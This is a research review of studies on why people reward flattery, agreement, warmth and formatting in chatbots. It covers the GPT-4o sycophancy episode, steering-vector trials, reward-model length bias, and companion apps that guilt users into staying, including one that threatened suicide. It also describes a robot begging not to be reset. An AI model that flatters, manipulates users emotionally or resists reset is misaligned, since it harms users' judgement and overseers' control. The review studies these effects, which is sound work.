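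An article on office politics, *Political Skills which Increase Income*, reproduces Gordon's results for each tactic from 69 studies as Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings with and without the tactic, divided by the standard deviation. Flattery had an effect of 0.31, agreeing with the other person's opinions 0.23 and doing favours 0.05. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person who has been flattered gives a higher rating than one who has not about 59 per cent of the time, and the figure for agreement is about 56 per cent. Flattery was the most effective tactic with superiors, equals and subordinates, although agreement came close between equals.

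That fits prediction 2 poorly, but other results in the same analysis fit it better. Ingratiation worked less well when the target noticed it, and its average effect outside the laboratory was negative. A commenter on the article pointed out that the setting no longer mattered once Gordon controlled for how obvious the ingratiation was, so colleagues may just be better than laboratory volunteers at spotting it. But these results cover ingratiation as a whole, so they don't show whether praise loses more of its effect than agreement does when people recognize it as ingratiation.

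Flattery may still appeal to people who see through it. Medical Economics describes an experiment by Chan and Sengupta in which 55 students received an excessively flattering message from a shop. The shop's motive was obvious, yet the flattery made the students rate it higher, both when they had little time to think and when they were asked again a few days later. The effect was stronger in students who had engaged in self-criticism and weaker in those who had practised self-affirmation. According to the abstract of the 2010 paper, quoted in *Does insincere flattery work?*, a favourable first reaction persists alongside the considered judgment that discounts the compliment, and the first reaction has more influence on what follows. A user might therefore dismiss a chatbot's compliment as insincere and still come back the next day.

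### Recipients and onlookers

Most of the research on who falls for flattery supports prediction 3. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) cites 2002 work by Roos Vonk to explain that recipients judge a flatterer kindly because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves, while onlookers, who get no such benefit, more often suspect a motive. The paper also cites Fogg and Nass's 1997 study of flattering computers to argue that validation makes it hard for the recipient to stay objective.

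In thirteen studies with 4,612 people, onlookers often concluded that a leader who granted favours to a flatterer was naive, and so thought the leader less competent. A paid annotator is in much the same position as these onlookers. If somebody checks her work, she also has a reason not to seem taken in by a compliment to a stranger.

On the prestige account, onlookers should learn something about a person from the compliments that person receives, and some evidence suggests they do. Rogers and colleagues cite research in which flattery raised the recipient's social status. In an experiment that one of its researchers described in Fortune (2016), newcomers to a job saw an employee flatter a supervisor. The flattery hardly affected their impression of the supervisor if the supervisor then spoke warmly of the employee. Onlookers seem to rely on other people's flattery mainly when they have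 little other information about the recipient.

Two Italian experiments give a different answer. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, asked students to read a speech by an invented candidate who praised either the students' own group, another group or nobody. In the first experiment, with 63 students, the candidate's average score on a 7-point scale was 5.31 when he praised the readers' own department, 4.98 when he praised the philosophy department and 4.61 when he praised nobody. Only the difference between the highest and lowest scores was statistically significant. The second experiment had 134 students and more distant groups:

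| Audience of the speech | With praise | Without praise | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University students | 4.52 | 4.27 | 0.25 |
| Farmers | 4.34 | 4.02 | 0.32 |

Students liked a candidate more when he flattered his audience, whether or not they belonged to it, and those outside the audience were no more suspicious than those in it. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that people who hear a speaker say kind things about others think he is kind.

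With about 33 students in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of half a point for recipients. The praise was also mild and addressed to a whole category of people. A student has less to gain from hearing that students are creative than from hearing that her own essay is. When the flattery is personal, as in the studies of salespeople that Cavazza and Guidetti review, onlookers do judge the flatterer less favourably than the recipient does.

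### How often chatbots approve

Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. They gave these requests to 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and counted how many answers explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided they were. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

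The paper's headline result is that the models approved "49% more often than humans". News reports differ on whether this means per cent or percentage points, but the paper's chart shows that it means percentage points. On requests for advice, people approved 39 per cent of the time, and each model's bar shows its difference from that figure. The average difference is 48, so the models approved about 87 per cent of the time. If the difference were a relative increase, they would have approved only 58 per cent of the time. The Decoder also reads the chart in percentage points, and puts the models 38 to 55 points above the human baseline. The headline 49 probably combines this result with that from the Reddit quarrels, where the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of cases and the human baseline was zero.

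That baseline is zero by construction because the researchers kept only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. Any mistake a model made about these posts therefore counted as approval. The models also gave a verdict instead of advice, because the prompt limited them to one of two abbreviations (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

The 87 per cent figure has a different weakness in that it excludes answers that took no explicit position. The typical model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. The researchers also counted the excluded answers in other ways and report that models still approved more often than people did. On the harmful acts, models approved in 47 per cent of the answers that took a position, but there was no human comparison. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so they don't describe the chatbots of late 2026.

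### Approval in a quarrel

Approval matters most when it changes what people do next. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval. Moral trust, the belief that the adviser has integrity, is measured from 0 to 7, and all the other measures use 7-point scales.

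| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving ones. The approving replies were much less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

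The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, which was otherwise identical. These participants trusted it more and rated it higher, but approval changed their view of the quarrel about as much as it did for those who thought an AI had written it. People described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, according to the preprint, and those who thought their adviser more objective were affected more.

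These experiments did not include a neutral reply. In the live conversations, the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the approving chatbot's higher ratings show that people prefer approval to condemnation. They might like a tactful adviser who asks about the other person as much as one who approves. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

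It is also unclear how many of the people who discussed their own quarrels were misled. The researchers assigned each chatbot's verdict at random and deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants will have been right not to apologise. Nobody asked them weeks later whether they were glad of the advice. The case for exploitation is stronger for the imagined quarrels, where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, though their vote is a poor measure of that person's reflective interest.

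### Warmth and approval together

One of the experiments with imagined quarrels comes close to comparing open flattery with approval. The researchers wrote each reply in two styles, one neutral and the other like a close friend's, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". Approval strongly affected participants' sense of being right and their willingness to apologise, but the friendly style had no detectable effect on either.

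Approval and a friendly style did interact in their effect on moral trust. In a neutral reply, approval raised moral trust by 0.61 points, but a friendly style removed nearly all of that gain. Participants seem to have been a little suspicious of replies that were both warm and approving. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites other experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic. These results bear on prediction 2 only indirectly, because a friendly style is not a compliment.

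### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case of excessive praise by a chatbot lasted a few days. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company saw from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

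In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which had produced supportive but disingenuous answers. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several reward signals and that the main one had been limiting sycophancy. The update's changes, including the new signal from users' clicks, weakened that main signal's influence. The company added that users' feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

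A small change in the weighting of feedback signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a plain one, while clicks score it 0.5 above. If clicks make up 30 per cent of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall and training makes flattery rarer. At 45 per cent, it scores 0.06 higher and flattery becomes more common. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real ones.

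OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. It also observed that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

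Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users soon noticed the over-the-top flattery. This looks like receiver resistance, but a trial shortly before had been favourable. People may have enjoyed a compliment in their first conversation and been tired of it by the tenth. The trial may also have measured the average user, while the complaints came from an annoyed minority. Some of the critics were probably onlookers reading other people's conversations online, where a compliment to a stranger is easier to laugh at. OpenAI has not published data that could separate these explanations.

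The flattery was also the easiest part of the problem to see. OpenAI said the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well. A version that did all this in a sober tone might have drawn far fewer complaints.

### How users notice flattery

Noshin and colleagues studied how people talk about sycophancy on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, looking for common themes in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users recognised flattery by its stock phrases. One complained that the chatbot began every answer to his technical questions by praising the question, when he wanted it to just answer. Others mentioned openings such as "Perfect" and "Fantastic", or approval unrelated to the quality of the idea.

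Users had to work harder to detect unwarranted agreement than stock praise. Some proposed business ideas they knew were bad, and the chatbot endorsed them. Others pretended to be somebody else, put the same question to a rival chatbot or looked for contradictions between answers. Users have to be suspicious already to run such checks, whereas they can spot stock praise in the first line of a reply. This supports the reasoning behind prediction 2, that people are better defended against open praise than against agreement.

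The study can't show how common the defence is. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so nearly everyone who wrote them had noticed the problem. By their rough word-based count, about 9 per cent of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. Some users wanted the affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health. Some of these users may have recognised the flattery and still wanted it on reflection, in which case it doesn't exploit them.

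### The verdict on prediction 2

A direct test would add a compliment, an endorsement of the user's view, both or neither to the same chatbot answers. None of the experiments described above did this. Cheng and colleagues varied approval and tone but left out praise, and Gordon compared praise with agreement from people, not chatbots.

Prediction 2 fails if open praise raises ratings as consistently as agreement does, and between people it seems to. In Gordon's analysis, flattery had a larger average effect than agreement and was the most effective tactic for every kind of target. Agreement has also proved less dependable than assumed. In the five-country dataset that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when users made false claims about morality or relationships.

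So the prediction is probably wrong as stated, at least for ordinary amounts of praise. Gordon's result on obvious ingratiation, the loss of trust in replies that were both warm and approving, and the complaints about GPT-4o all support a narrower version, in which praise loses its advantage once people recognise it as a habit or a tactic. Even this version calls for caution, because Chan and Sengupta's shoppers responded to flattery whose motive was plain.

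Approving of someone's conduct in a quarrel amounts to taking their side, and Cheng and colleagues found that people reward it. But they did not compare it with agreement on a neutral fact. Without that comparison, the results also don't show that raters treat agreement as a sign of alliance.

### The verdict on prediction 3

The evidence on personal compliments between people favours prediction 3. Vonk's research and the studies of salespeople both found that recipients judge a flatterer more kindly than onlookers do. Cavazza and Guidetti's experiments count against the prediction, but they were small and tested praise of whole groups.

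For chatbots the prediction is still open. In the closest comparison, by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated an approving reply about 9 per cent higher than a disapproving one, whether the quarrel was imaginary or their own. A stronger reaction to approval of their own conduct would have supported the prediction. However, the two experiments used different replies, and participants with an imaginary quarrel were told to put themselves in the user's place, so they were not really onlookers. OpenAI's testers had doubts about a model that ordinary users liked. They may have been less susceptible because they were asking test questions with nothing personal at stake, but their expertise could explain the difference just as well.

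Even a clear success would not distinguish the prestige account from the simpler view that people enjoy feeling good about themselves. Chan and Sengupta's experiment slightly favours the simpler view. Self-affirmation made students less responsive to the shop's flattery, though thinking well of yourself in private doesn't raise your social standing. If praise worked mainly by informing people about their standing, self-affirmation should not have weakened its effect. A defender of the prestige account could reply that self-esteem evolved to track social standing, and that the exercise raised self-esteem without changing the students' standing.

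## Attention, warmth and attachment

Unlike a compliment, a chatbot's friendly interest in someone can continue every day for months. A rating given after one answer is poor evidence of how that person will feel in the fourth week. Prediction 4 is that ratings of social cues fall with later experience, while ratings of usefulness hold steady. Prediction 5 is that the appeal of these cues peaks at a moderate dose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came close to testing both predictions in two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults.

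### A dial for friendliness

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. In their study, relationship-seeking behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user.

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. The researchers trained another such list, a steering vector *v*, and added it at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

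$$\text{steered activations} = \text{activations} + \lambda v$$

To find *v*, they used about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and subtracting it made the other more probable. The number λ controls how warm or formal the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and the trials used settings from −1, the most formal, to 1, the warmest, in steps of 0.5.

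A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it by asking for a different style. When simulated users did so mid-conversation, friendliness shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale in instructed models and by less than 0.25 in strongly steered ones.

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the shorter one, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions roughly a month later. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a setting of the dial, to a subject (personal wellbeing or British policy) and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations, though memory made little difference.

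After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Once a week they rated their attachment to it, including separation distress (how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over). At the start and end of the trial, they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social ties.

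### The first conversation and the twentieth

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The table gives the difference between the two groups over the whole month, except for future intentions, which the researchers compared at the end.

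| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Lead of relationship-seeking versions |
| --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |

Separation distress, a measure of attachment, instead rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret this combination as wanting something more while liking it less. Individually, 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one,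 one more person would show it.

Relationship-seeking had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and formal versions was zero (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), so any effect was very small. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this advantage also shrank over the month. Everyone in the trials talked to a chatbot at least once, so the results cannot show how they would have fared without one.

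### The verdict on prediction 4

Developers usually collect ratings after a single interaction, which is when the warm versions looked best. A developer who relied on first-day engagingness ratings would have overestimated the warm versions' lead at the end of the month nearly threefold. She would not have made this mistake with helpfulness ratings, because they hardly differed between versions and did not change significantly over time. This is close to the contrast in prediction 4.

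The match is inexact because nobody rated the same answer twice or learned how the advice had turned out. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers lowered their ratings after learning the outcome, but the chatbot had misinformed them about products, not offered them attention.

Novelty could also explain the result, since people may tire of a chatty companion within weeks, whatever their ancestors were like. But only about half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions. The warm versions' engagingness fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month, while the formal versions' rose by 0.19. People may have got used to whichever version they had. The fall is also small on a 100-point scale, and few users would notice it.

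Ratings of usefulness did not hold steady everywhere either. People who discussed personal matters found the chatbot less and less helpful compared with those who discussed policy. In a conversation about grief or a failing relationship, "helpful" may partly mean comforting, so the rating may depend on a social cue.

The prediction therefore holds in a modest form, in that first impressions overstate the lasting appeal of warmth more than they overstate usefulness. The trials do not show that people changed their ratings because they discovered that the chatbot's attention was worth less than a friend's. The decline is evidence against the explanation based on good manners, but boredom could still explain it.

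### The verdict on prediction 5

Engagement, attachment, the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. A fair test requires a setting that would be excessively warm in a human friend, and λ = 1 probably qualifies. Kirk and colleagues describe it as overtly relationship-seeking and suggest that its emotional displays exceeded what users expect of a machine. But the study had only two settings above zero, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

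The trials give little support to the prediction's claim that suspicion causes the peak. Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that reminisces about its schooldays may put people off because the claim is absurd, not because they suspect an ulterior motive. Strong steering could also have made the replies worse, though the 297 participants in a preliminary study noticed no significant loss of coherence.

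The setting also changed many things at once. It changed jokes, emotion and self-disclosure together, so the peak may not apply to praise alone.

Even if the peak is real, it would protect users less than it seems to, because training that maximised ratings would settle at the most appealing dose, which in these trials also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.28.

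### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

Kirk and colleagues report that the steering vector also changed the model's average score on sycophancy tests, which rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5. If warm answers also tend to be agreeable, raters who care only about warmth can make a model more sycophantic without intending to.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested the link between warmth and accuracy by fine-tuning five models, including GPT-4o. For the training data, GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving their content. After training on the new replies, the models answered questions about trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

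Their error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The rise was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, but only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

To test whether fine-tuning alone caused the additional errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points below those of the originals to 3 points above. The warm models had apparently not just become less capable, since they did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

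The rewriting instructions in this experiment, reproduced in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), asked for replies like those of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and for "validating their feelings". Training on the replies of a good therapist, who can be warm while disagreeing, might have a different effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest trying it.

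Another team partly failed to replicate the result. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, rebuilt the training data with about ten times as many conversations and used three smaller models. They added a comparison that the first study lacked, in which models trained on the original replies with no change of tone. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three models:

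| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common falsehoods | −7 | −6 |
| Trivia | −7 | −7 |
| Medicine | −5 | −5 |

Here the training lowered accuracy regardless of tone. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between long chats and short test questions.

That explanation does not account for the cold models in the first study, which trained on the same kind of chats and lost little accuracy, possibly because GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies, while the original replies came from older versions of ChatGPT. If the older replies were worse, training on them would lower accuracy and could hide a loss caused by warmth. Shi and colleagues also did not give these models questions in which a sad user states a false belief, which had widened the gap in the first study. Their separate test of sycophancy could show little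 deterioration, because the three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95 per cent of the time before training.

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the models on 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the tests. Uniform warmth now reduced accuracy only slightly on most tests. But all three warm models did 9 to 23 points worse on a test of honesty, which measured whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. When the researchers instead matched the tone to the task, with firm replies to false beliefs and warm ones to people in distress, honesty scores fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third.

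The evidence that warmth training makes models less honest under pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them lose knowledge in general. How much honesty they lose seems to depend on how developers teach warmth, and the loss may be avoidable.

### Attachment and caregiving

Companion chatbots, which are built for friendship or romance, can ask for attention as well as give it. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that they engage two innate systems, attachment and caregiving. Attachment moves people in distress to seek comfort from a protective figure. Companions are always available and reliably validating, so De Freitas expects them to trigger attachment especially strongly, as a supernormal stimulus would. In one study, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family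 member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. But people who keep using a companion app may have been unusually ready to become attached to one.

The second system is caregiving, which moves people to protect someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. A companion that says it is lonely may engage both systems. A user who leaves it has to give up a source of comfort and also abandon something that appears to need her.

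The desire to respond to apparent need fits the definition of an exploitable preference, although apparent need was not among the five cues ranked earlier. Comforting a distressed friend or child helps them, and in the past it probably helped the comforter too. A chatbot can effortlessly produce similar pleas for comfort, but as far as anyone knows, responding to them helps nobody.

De Freitas derives two untested predictions from the proposal. First, making users more attached to a companion, for example through personalisation, should make its pleas more effective. Second, if people neglect human company for a chatbot, feelings of responsibility towards it should help explain why, even after researchers account for attachment.

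### Chatbots that discourage users from leaving

Some companion apps already respond to a goodbye with an emotional appeal. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user of six apps, chat for four exchanges and then say farewell. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with one of six tactics. Some replies induced guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others aroused curiosity, for instance by offering a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

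De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed out of curiosity and anger at the pressure, rather than enjoyment. Neither motive is concern for the chatbot, so these experiments give the caregiving proposal little direct support, although De Freitas later cited them in its favour. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Prediction 5 was based on this kind of resistance.

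A user who stays to argue would probably not click thumbs up, but an app that counts messages or minutes would record the argument as a success. These replies are therefore better evidence of what engagement measures could reward than of what ratings reward. The audit also cannot show whether the companies designed the replies, whether training reinforced them or whether the models imitated romantic fiction.

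Chen and Hiniker (2026) examined users' responses more closely in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. A student told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. His companion was ChatGPT, so this behaviour also occurs outside apps built for romance.

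In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to end the relationship. It was playing a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from anything that training had rewarded. The study also cannot establish how common such behaviour is, because it had only sixteen volunteers, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships online.

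People can feel responsible for a machine without any sophisticated manipulation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. The paper also discusses the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet that distressed many children by dying when they neglected it. No one trained the toy on ratings, and it could not hold a conversation. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that companion apps could offer users a similarly happy way to part.

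### A robot that pleads

Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026), in *When a feature becomes a bug*, studied responses to a robot's plea not to be reset as a possible case of evolutionary mismatch. They asked 519 people to imagine that their home robot had a defect that might endanger the household. The manufacturer wanted them to reset it, which would erase its memories. The robot begged them not to and appealed to their shared past. Each participant saw one of six pictures of the robot, with a male or female face that looked human, ambiguous or plainly robotic. They then rated their willingness to reset it from 0 to 10.

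People with a stronger tendency to attribute minds to animals, machines and natural objects were more reluctant to reset the robot, as Hromatko and colleagues had predicted. The effect was small, about a third of a point for each point on the ten-point scale measuring that tendency. More empathetic people expected to feel worse about resetting the robot but were no less willing to do it. A human-looking face made no significant difference to the decision, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

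That result fits poorly with the simple idea that a more human cue draws a stronger response. However, a still picture may be a weak cue compared with a spoken appeal, and Hromatko and colleagues acknowledge that a video or a live exchange might have had more effect. All the participants also read the same plea, with no silent robot for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether pleading changed anyone's mind.

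Most of them seem to have resisted it, since the published statistics imply an average willingness to reset the robot of just over 8 out of 10. But the choice was hypothetical, and the robot was new to them, unlike a companion that someone has confided in for a year.

The link between attributing minds and reluctance does not need an evolutionary explanation either. Anyone who believes a robot has a mind has a reason to spare it, whether the belief comes from an ancient instinct, a film or what the robot says.

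## Length, formatting and confident tone

Length and formatting have little to do with friendship or status, and people can like a numbered list without attributing a mind to the chatbot that wrote it. This makes length and formatting a useful comparison for social cues such as praise, agreement and attention. Prediction 6 is that models exploit social cues more than these features. If so, the gap between the preferences of ordinary raters and those of informed, unhurried raters should be larger for social cues.

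### Longer answers and better answers

Researchers noticed the effect of length early, probably because length is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that length correlated with the choices recorded in preference datasets. They also trained a model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The model learned to write long, lower-quality answers, according to the summary by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

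The correlation alone doesn't show that raters like length, since they may be rewarding extra information. But if a reward model learns to give higher scores for length instead of information, training will produce padding that raters didn't want.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the two possibilities. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites helps cancel side effects of rewriting. The five features were length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here meant validating the user's view and echoing their language.

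For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three judgements per pair. Paid online raters judged four of the features and had to explain each choice. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions needed expert knowledge. The table shows how often people preferred the exaggerated version, and how often four public reward models did on average.

| Exaggerated feature | People | Reward models |
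| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists | About the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly below people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much lower than the models | About 61% |

People rejected padding about two times in three, while the reward models usually scored padded answers higher. A chatbot trained with these reward models would therefore give longer answers than careful raters want. That bias would come from the reward models, whereas the preference for lists came from people.

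The reward models' bias toward jargon may come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4 per cent of the time. Those answers may have won because they were better informed, and the reward models could have learned to score the jargon itself highly. When the answers differed mainly in jargon, people strongly preferred the plain one.

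Sycophancy made little difference to people's choices. But only about 85 pairs of answers had a clear winner, so the true share of choices favouring the sycophantic answer could be roughly 40 to 60 per cent. The raters were also reading answers addressed to somebody else. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, so a developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could introduce a social bias that the human raters did not show.

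### Correcting public rankings for style

Style also affects public rankings of chatbots. In 2024 three researchers at Chatbot Arena, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, tried to separate style from substance in the site's votes. This kind of correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B + c\,d)}}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the strengths of the two models, *d* measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and *c* is the effect of style, which the researchers estimate from the votes. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.41. If style accounts for 0.20 of that 0.41, A would win about 55 per cent of votes when both answers have the same style.

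The correction treats all length alike, so a model that writes longer answers because it explains more loses credit for the explanation along with the padding. A corrected ranking also doesn't change what voters like, so a developer who trains directly on the votes still has the original problem.

### What drives choices in seven datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified features from the data, whereas most studies of bias begin with a feature the researchers already suspect. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then described each difference using only about four of 32 features. A language model read examples of each feature and gave it a name, such as "uses emojis".

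The researchers then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming. An effect of +19 means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5 per cent of the time and loses 40.5. On the same scale, though without the correction for length, the 59 per cent preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found is +18. These are some of the results for five of the datasets:

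| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| | Refusing the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
| | Optimism without criticism | +12 |
| | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Affirmation or good wishes | 0 |
| | Uncertainty or evasion instead of an answer | −14 |
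| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply | +44 |
| | General emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| | Definite opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Raters preferred direct answers and structured formatting in many datasets, while most other preferences depended on who was rating and what they were discussing. In PRISM, where people talked to chatbots about contentious topics like abortion and religion, raters disliked both definite opinions and refusals to take any position. Reddit users and Arena voters favoured flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF raters disliked them. Reddit users also favoured a critical stance that emphasised harm, while raters in Community Alignment disliked it.

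The named features don't include praise or agreement with the user. The nearest equivalents, such as affirmation, encouragement and emotional support, had effects between 0 and +10. This is weak evidence that social cues matter little, because the method compares answers without using the user's message. It can detect a numbered list, but it will often miss that an answer repeats what the user already believes.

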